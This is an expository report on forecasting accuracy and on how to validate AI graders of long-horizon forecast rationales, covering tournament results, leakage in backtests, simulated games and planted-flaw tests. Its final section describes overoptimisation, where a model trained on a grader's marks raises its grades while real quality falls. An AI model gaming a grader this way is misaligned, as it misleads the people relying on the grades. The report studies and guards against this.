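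By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. For one of these measures, AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

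Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules tend to predict well.

The institute then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their views on risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

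Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions despite this result. The average accuracy of the tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and with only 38 questions, luck could have strongly affected the scores, so the test had little variation in skill to compare with long-term forecasts. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right. The institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with results from 2030 and 2050, which will directly test whether short-term accuracy carries over.

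The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their greater fear of AI is justified. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will solve hard mathematics problems could still be wrong that it will cause a catastrophe. A prediction of catastrophe also depends on assumptions about how people will deploy AI systems and whether they will keep control of them, and mathematics results can't confirm those assumptions.

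### Why sound arguments leave the dispute open

In a follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

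Both groups could have reasoned perfectly. Suppose they agree that a new piece of evidence is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's odds by four, so the worried group goes from 20% to 50% and the sceptics go from 0.12% to 0.48%. Both have handled the evidence correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 50. To bring the sceptics up to the worried group's original 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

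The dispute is therefore mostly about the starting point for a forecast. One reader of the tournament report describes it as a choice between the outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened, and the inside view, which starts from how this particular technology works. Humanity has never gone extinct, so the outside view gives a low probability of extinction. Someone who thinks machines more capable than people have no real precedent will reject that comparison. Near-term results are of limited help in settling the dispute, because the most and least worried forecasters made largely similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators.

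Two forecasters can give the same probability for different reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two figures. Outcome scoring gives both forecasts the same score, but a reader can question each assumption separately, and events may soon show which forecaster was wrong about the regime's survival.

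Process grading can still narrow a long-range dispute by catching false facts, bad arithmetic and double-counted evidence. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* goes too far when it compares the tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls, because readers can check a forecaster's rationale. But once both sides have corrected their mistakes, a grader can only prefer one of them by deciding which comparison fits the question. A rubric built from short-term results would probably favour the outside view, because predicting no change has worked well on questions that resolve within a few years. Predicting no change also means giving human extinction a probability of zero, and if that forecast is wrong, no forecaster will be alive to score it.

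## How can a grader of long-horizon judgments be validated?

The health ministry can't test a grader on outcomes from 2041, but it can check for most other ways the grader could fail. Researchers have separately used or recommended most of the eight tests below, but no single source proposes the whole sequence. Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), the reasoning patterns that a language model scores in a rationale, have progressed furthest through the sequence.

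| Test | What a bad result would refute | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use in advance | That the grade suits the purpose its users have in mind | EQMs, for the main analysis |
| 2. Grade again with other graders and prompts | That the grade describes the text and not the grader | EQMs and the intelligence rating scale |
| 3. Compare grades with resolved questions | That the grade is related to accuracy | EQMs; across whole models only for Prophet Arena's judge |
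| 4. Compare the grade with cheaper information | That the grade adds anything | EQMs, for length and track record |
| 5. Hold out whole subjects and later periods | That the grade works on new kinds of question | EQMs, for later periods |
| 6. Compare one month, one year and longer | That short-term validity carries over | No grader |
| 7. Plant known flaws in matched rationales | That the grader notices bad reasoning | Graders of maths solutions |
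| 8. Repeat the tests after training on the grade | That the grade still works as a target | Medical and science rubrics, in part |

### Decide what the grade is for

Grades can be good enough to help discard the weakest forecasts from a large pile but nearly useless for certifying that one forecast deserves the ministry's trust.

Suppose the ministry collects 300 forecasts and discards the 100 with the worst grades, and that grades correlate with accuracy at 0.19, as EQMs did for single forecasts. If grades and accuracy follow a bell curve, the average grade rises by 0.545 standard deviations, so average accuracy rises by 0.19 × 0.545, or 0.10 standard deviations. Based on the ACE tournament results published by Karvetski and colleagues, this is a gain of between 0.01 and 0.03 Brier points. The gain is small, but grading cost them less than a cent per rationale. About 42 of the 100 discarded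 forecasts would have been better than average, but losing them matters little to a ministry that still has 200 others.

Now suppose the ministry has a single forecast, with a grade at the 90th percentile. The forecast's expected accuracy is only 0.24 standard deviations above average, and it has a 60% chance of being more accurate than the average forecast, compared with 50% without the grade. The grade explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. EQMs would probably do even worse here than the bell curve suggests, because they hardly distinguish good forecasts from excellent ones.

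Writing down the purpose in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever use fits the results. Karvetski and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and data filters in March 2025, before scoring the full sample, although they had already tried the scoring on 10,000 rationales. They later added comparisons with track records and human ratings, and a test on the Team Dynamics experiment, all of which they describe as exploratory. A ministry that cares most about those comparisons has good reason to want them repeated with a plan fixed in advance.

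### Check that the grade describes the text

If two competent graders give the same rationale very different marks, the marks reflect the graders more than the rationale. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored the sixty EQM patterns, their scores correlated at 0.65. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. The models agreed closely on statistical reasoning but only slightly on some other patterns. Six changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns, left between 82% and 95% of GPT-4o's scores the same.

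These figures are respectable for short rationales. The ministry would need to repeat the test on documents like its own, since two models that agree on 35-word rationales may not agree on ten-page documents.

### Allow for noise in the grades and the outcomes

Luck in the outcomes weakens the correlation that a study can observe, just as unreliable grading does. The attenuation formula combines the two effects:

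*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*(grade) × *R*(accuracy)).

*R*(grade) is the reliability of the grades, as in the Spearman-Brown calculations. *R*(accuracy) is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that is not due to luck, meaning the share that would remain if history ran again from the same starting point and gave the same forecasts new outcomes.

Suppose the grades have a reliability of 0.8 and their observed correlation with accuracy is 0.19. If only a tenth of the variation in accuracy scores would recur if history were rerun, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.28, which implies a true correlation of 0.67. If half would recur, the square root is 0.63 and the true correlation is only 0.30. The ministry can measure *R*(grade) by grading the same texts again, but it can't rerun history, so it usually has to estimate *R*(accuracy) with a statistical model.

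This matters for certifying a single forecast, because the ministry wants to know whether the probability is sound, not whether the forecaster will get lucky. With luck removed, a rationale at the 90th percentile has an 83% chance of coming with a better-than-average forecast in the first case and a 64% chance in the second. Even an 83% chance is not enough to certify the forecast, because the average forecast may itself be badly wrong, especially about an event fifteen years away.

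The formula assumes that errors in the grades are unrelated to luck in the outcomes. A grader that remembers the outcomes breaks this assumption because it can give higher grades to forecasts that were merely lucky. The observed correlation can then be higher than the true one.

### Count the independent judgments

A correlation of 0.19 is hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

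*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)).

| Correlation to detect | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.19 | 215 |
| 0.10 | 780 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 |

The 42,809 rationales in the Team Dynamics experiment concerned only 24 questions, so the experiment may not pass as easily as the number of rationales suggests. Suppose that on one question, 300 people with good grades forecast 10% and 300 people with bad grades forecast 40%. That question's outcome decides all 90,000 comparisons between the two groups, because the well-graded forecasts are all more accurate if the event doesn't happen and all less accurate if it does.

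Real forecasts vary more than that, so the problem is less extreme. Let *m* be the number of rationales per question and *ρ* the correlation between their results, meaning how far they tend to support or contradict the grader together. As with judges who share errors, the *n* rationales then carry only about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With about 1,784 rationales per question, the 42,809 would count as about 2,270 if *ρ* were 0.01 and only about 240 if it were 0.1. In the second case, a million more rationales on the same 24 questions would add almost nothing. Karvetski and colleagues ranked the forecasts within each question, which removes differences in difficulty but not this problem, since every rank on a question depends on the same outcome.

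A safer analysis calculates the correlation separately for each question and treats the 24 correlations as the data. If they averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.04 and the evidence would be strong. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08 and the evidence would be borderline.

### Find out what the grade adds

A grade could correlate with accuracy only because it reflects something the ministry already knows, most obviously the forecast itself. A grader that sees an unusual probability may give the rationale a lower grade because of it.

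Suppose grades correlate with accuracy at 0.19. Closeness to the median forecast correlates with accuracy at 0.30 and with the grades at 0.50. The partial correlation, which measures the link between grades and accuracy among forecasts equally close to the median, is

(0.19 − 0.50 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.30²)) = 0.05.

The grade still adds a little, but detecting it now takes about 3,100 independent judgments instead of 215. Many validation studies would be large enough to detect the 0.19 but far too small to show that any of it came from the reasoning.

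The ministry should make the same adjustment for the length of the text and the author's track record. Karvetski and colleagues found that EQMs predicted the accuracy of single forecasts much better than length did and slightly better than track record did. They compared these predictors side by side, which doesn't show how much a grade adds for someone who already knows the track record. Nobody has yet separated the predictive value of EQMs from that of the forecast probability.

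With AI systems, another possibility is that the grader is only recognising strong models. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation between grades and outcomes among answers from the same model. If the correlation disappears, the ministry could learn as much from a leaderboard.

### Hold out whole subjects and later years

A developer who tries many rubrics will find one that does well by luck. If the developer tests twenty worthless rubrics, unrelated to one another, on the same 215 independent judgments, the best will show a correlation of about 0.13 on average. The developer needs to test that rubric on fresh questions to find out that it is worthless.

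For single forecasts, Karvetski and colleagues held out whole questions, so no outcome used to set the weights also appeared in the test. For forecasters, they held out records that each covered one person in one season, so the training data could include the same person's record from another season and other people's records on the same questions. Their tests on later seasons and on Team Dynamics are therefore more convincing than the main figure for forecasters.

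Even a test on randomly chosen questions can be too easy. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and found that 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. If researchers split these questions at random, near-copies end up in both the set used to build the grader and the set used to test it. Holding out every conflict question would be a harder test of a grader built on the rest. The ministry should hold out every health question, since health is where it plans to use the grade.

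Different questions can also depend on the same event. Many questions asked in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain had a good chance of ranking first, and a grader tested on those questions might learn to reward that confidence. Paleka and colleagues recommend several test periods, each with its own forecast date and resolution dates. Otherwise, the same election can affect all of them.

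### Lengthen the horizon

To test whether a grader's validity declines as the horizon lengthens, researchers can ask forecasters about the same subject at several horizons. For example, they can ask whether a new virus will cause a certain number of deaths within a month, a year or five years. They then calculate the correlation between grades and accuracy at each horizon.

The observed correlation could be lower at five years even if the grader judged arguments as well as before. If distant outcomes depend more on luck, *R*(accuracy) falls, which lowers the observed correlation. But luck would be a poor explanation if the grade correlated with accuracy for a year and then stopped, while the forecasters' track records continued to correlate with it.

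Correlations measured at two horizons are not enough to predict the correlation at a third. Suppose the correlation is 0.19 at one month and 0.15 at one year. If it falls by the same amount every month, it reaches zero after about four and a half years, but if it falls by the same amount each time the horizon doubles, it is still 0.11 at fifteen years. The ministry would need results at horizons of several years to tell which pattern holds.

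Few such results exist. According to *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, most forecasts in Tetlock's work with IARPA looked at most 12 months ahead, and the longest 18 to 24 months. Tetlock describes a partial remedy called Bayesian question clustering, in which experts choose short-term events that would make a long-term scenario more or less likely. In one example, experts judged that a robot would be 2.5 times as likely to complete an army navigation course by 2020 if robotic warfare were going to be widespread by 2025. If a robot did complete the course, a 10% forecast of widespread robotic warfare would rise to about 22%. Forecasters can get early feedback this way, but the 2.5 is an expert judgment, so a grader validated against it could inherit the experts' mistakes.

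### Use the past, with models that don't know it

Researchers might not need to wait until 2041 if they use backtesting, which means testing a forecaster on past events. They can train a model only on text written before 2011, to approximate an AI system from 2010, then ask it about the years to 2025 and grade its rationales.

Such models exist, but they are small. He, Lv and colleagues trained a family of chat models with strict cutoff dates and describe the results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025). *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another family, with a separate model for each yearly cutoff. The largest models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have 4 billion parameters. Their language skills approach those of ordinary models of about that size, but they remain much weaker than the best open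 models.

A weak forecaster's rationales may be too poor to show whether a grader can judge a strong forecaster's arguments. The grader also needs an early training cutoff. A current model grading a 2010 forecast about pandemics has been trained on text about COVID-19, so it may favor whichever rationale emphasized the risk from coronaviruses. A grader trained only on older text would avoid this problem, but it might not be good enough at judging arguments.

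### How later information leaks in

Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage in backtests. In feature leakage, the material given to the forecaster contains information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model learned about the outcome during training.

Search engines are a common source of feature leakage, because web pages are edited without their dates being updated. Even correctly dated results can reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

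The choice of questions can also give away answers. If a tester in 2025 already knows whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask before a body was found. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

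Stated training cutoffs are not fully reliable either. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it did not know when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since news reports in October had already discussed a meeting. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

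Frozen collections of documents solve much of the search problem. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues saved about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025, so AI agents can research the questions repeatedly without seeing later news. The agents' training data must still end early enough not to reveal the answers. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained on data up to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing them.

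### Measuring the leak

The usual check for parametric leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

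They also proved that no amount of backtest data can separate the two by itself. If a model's Brier score on older questions is 0.15, its honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

Even a little leakage can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose a model would forecast 20% without leakage for an event that then happened, but faint traces of the outcome in its training data move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%. Its Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.16, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect recall would give. In general, moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth gives *w*(2 − *w*) of the full improvement. The distortion is largest for surprising events that the training data covered well, which are also the events most likely to dominate a test of long-range judgment.

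Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the model's cutoff, which reveals leakage there because forecasting skill should change gradually over time, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff. The second is to compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff is too early for it to know any of the answers. To test these methods, they deliberately leaked outcomes to one of two otherwise matched models. The methods detected the leak and tracked its size, and they found no leakage in the other model. Among leading models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

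The ministry could apply the same idea to a grader. If its grades correlate much better with accuracy on questions that resolved just before the grader's cutoff than on questions that resolved just after, the grader is probably recognising outcomes.

Evaluators can also look for leakage in the rationale. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits a rationale into separate claims, determines when each became knowable and estimates how much the late ones influenced the forecast. The method detects only the leaks that the model writes down.

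### Borrow answers from simulated worlds

Fifteen years can pass in minutes in a computer game, so forecasts about its distant future can be checked quickly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The computer then continues the game, and the researchers score the forecasts.

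Forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270, peaking at 0.287 in between. The forecasts were also overconfident about the distant future. In a related analysis, civilisations' treasuries at the longest horizons fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, instead of the expected one time in ten.

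A game can also remove luck if researchers replay the same starting position many times, as Lee and colleagues propose. If an event happens in 20 of 100 replays, its probability is about 20%, give or take 4 points. Researchers could score forecasts against that figure instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. *R*(accuracy) would then be close to 1, and a study could measure a grader's true correlation with accuracy almost directly and at every horizon, which no real dataset allows. Lee and colleagues have so far scored only forecasts, but the models could easily write rationales too.

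The answers to simulated questions may not be independent either. The benchmark's 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games, and one early war could affect hundreds of answers. But simulating more games is much easier than waiting for more real events such as pandemics.

Games can also show what would have happened otherwise. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change a civilisation's government or give it 500 gold, and play both versions. IARPA built its FOCUS programme around games for the same reason. IARPA explains in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that a review of an intelligence failure may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by checking their assumptions. That is a claim about events that never happened, and IARPA found little evidence on whether such lessons are usually right. The tradecraft standards that followed the Iraq failure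 are based on such lessons.

Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA's FOCUS programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. One was the game Civilization 5, which Tetlock says has the complexity, randomness and dependence on earlier events that make the real world hard to understand. IARPA reports that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary includes no figures. *The Ground Truth Program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate programme that tested social science methods by building simulated societies with known causes and having research teams try to discover them.

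Freeciv is very different from real cases. Its rules never change and its computer opponents follow fixed instructions, while a real government can invent an entirely new policy. Across 30 models, scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on real questions from ForecastBench. But they correlated about as well (0.48) with an index of general ability, so they may mostly reflect how capable a model is. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect people who reason well in simulated worlds to do better in the real one. If a grader failed in Freeciv at turn 270, the ministry would have good reason to doubt it, but success there would be much weaker evidence that it can grade judgments about 2041.

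### Plant flaws

The ministry can test a grader directly on fifteen-year rationales by taking sound ones and writing a second version of each with one flaw, keeping the forecast, length and style the same. A grader that can recognise bad reasoning should choose the original. The test doesn't require known outcomes, and about 200 unrelated pairs are enough to show that a grader that picks the sound version 60% of the time is doing better than chance.

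In the ministry's rationale for 12%, for example, the tester could present faster vaccine development and earlier vaccine delivery as two separate reasons for optimism, although they are largely the same reason. Some pairs should differ only by a harmless change, such as a reworded sentence or some padding, to check that the grader doesn't mark down every edit or reward length.

The best flaws to plant when testing a grader are mistakes that AI forecasters have actually made. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters look for reasoning errors in 130 of an AI agent's worst forecasts. In one case, a Nigerian lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president had threatened a total strike. The agent gave a further long strike a 72% chance. It had read that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. A better forecaster, which the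 researchers had built by combining several techniques, put the chance at 30%, and no such strike happened. A tester could recreate the error by deleting any mention of the meeting from a sound rationale.

The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24 of the 130 forecasts, which the researchers had chosen for being inaccurate. Some of the rest were probably reasonable forecasts of surprising events. The researchers also counted only errors that the agent repeated in a second run, so they may have missed occasional lapses. Still, a grader could catch every flaw of this kind and fail to flag most of the inaccurate forecasts. Planting flaws can reveal that a grader misses bad reasoning, but measuring how much those flaws matter requires outcomes.

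### Test again after training

A grader may pass all these tests but still fail once a developer trains a model on its grades, because overoptimisation can raise the grades while quality falls. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests on rationales from the trained model. The closest attempt so far trained a forecasting agent on reasoning grades and then measured its accuracy, which improved in most versions. This result doesn't show whether better forecasts still received higher grades after the training.

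The correlation may be lower when the test is repeated after training, because training makes grades more alike and a narrower range of grades lowers the correlation. If the standard deviation of the grades halves, a correlation of 0.19 falls to about 0.10 even if each point of the grade predicts as much as it did before, and detecting it takes about 840 independent judgments instead of 215. The narrower range could therefore explain a fall to 0.10, but a fall to zero would be cause for alarm.

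Planting new flaws helps here, because the trained model may have learned to avoid or hide the old ones. As in the rubric experiments, a separate grader kept out of training can show whether only the original grader's marks have risen. The ministry could still use the original grader on forecasts from other models, if their developers have not also trained on its grades.
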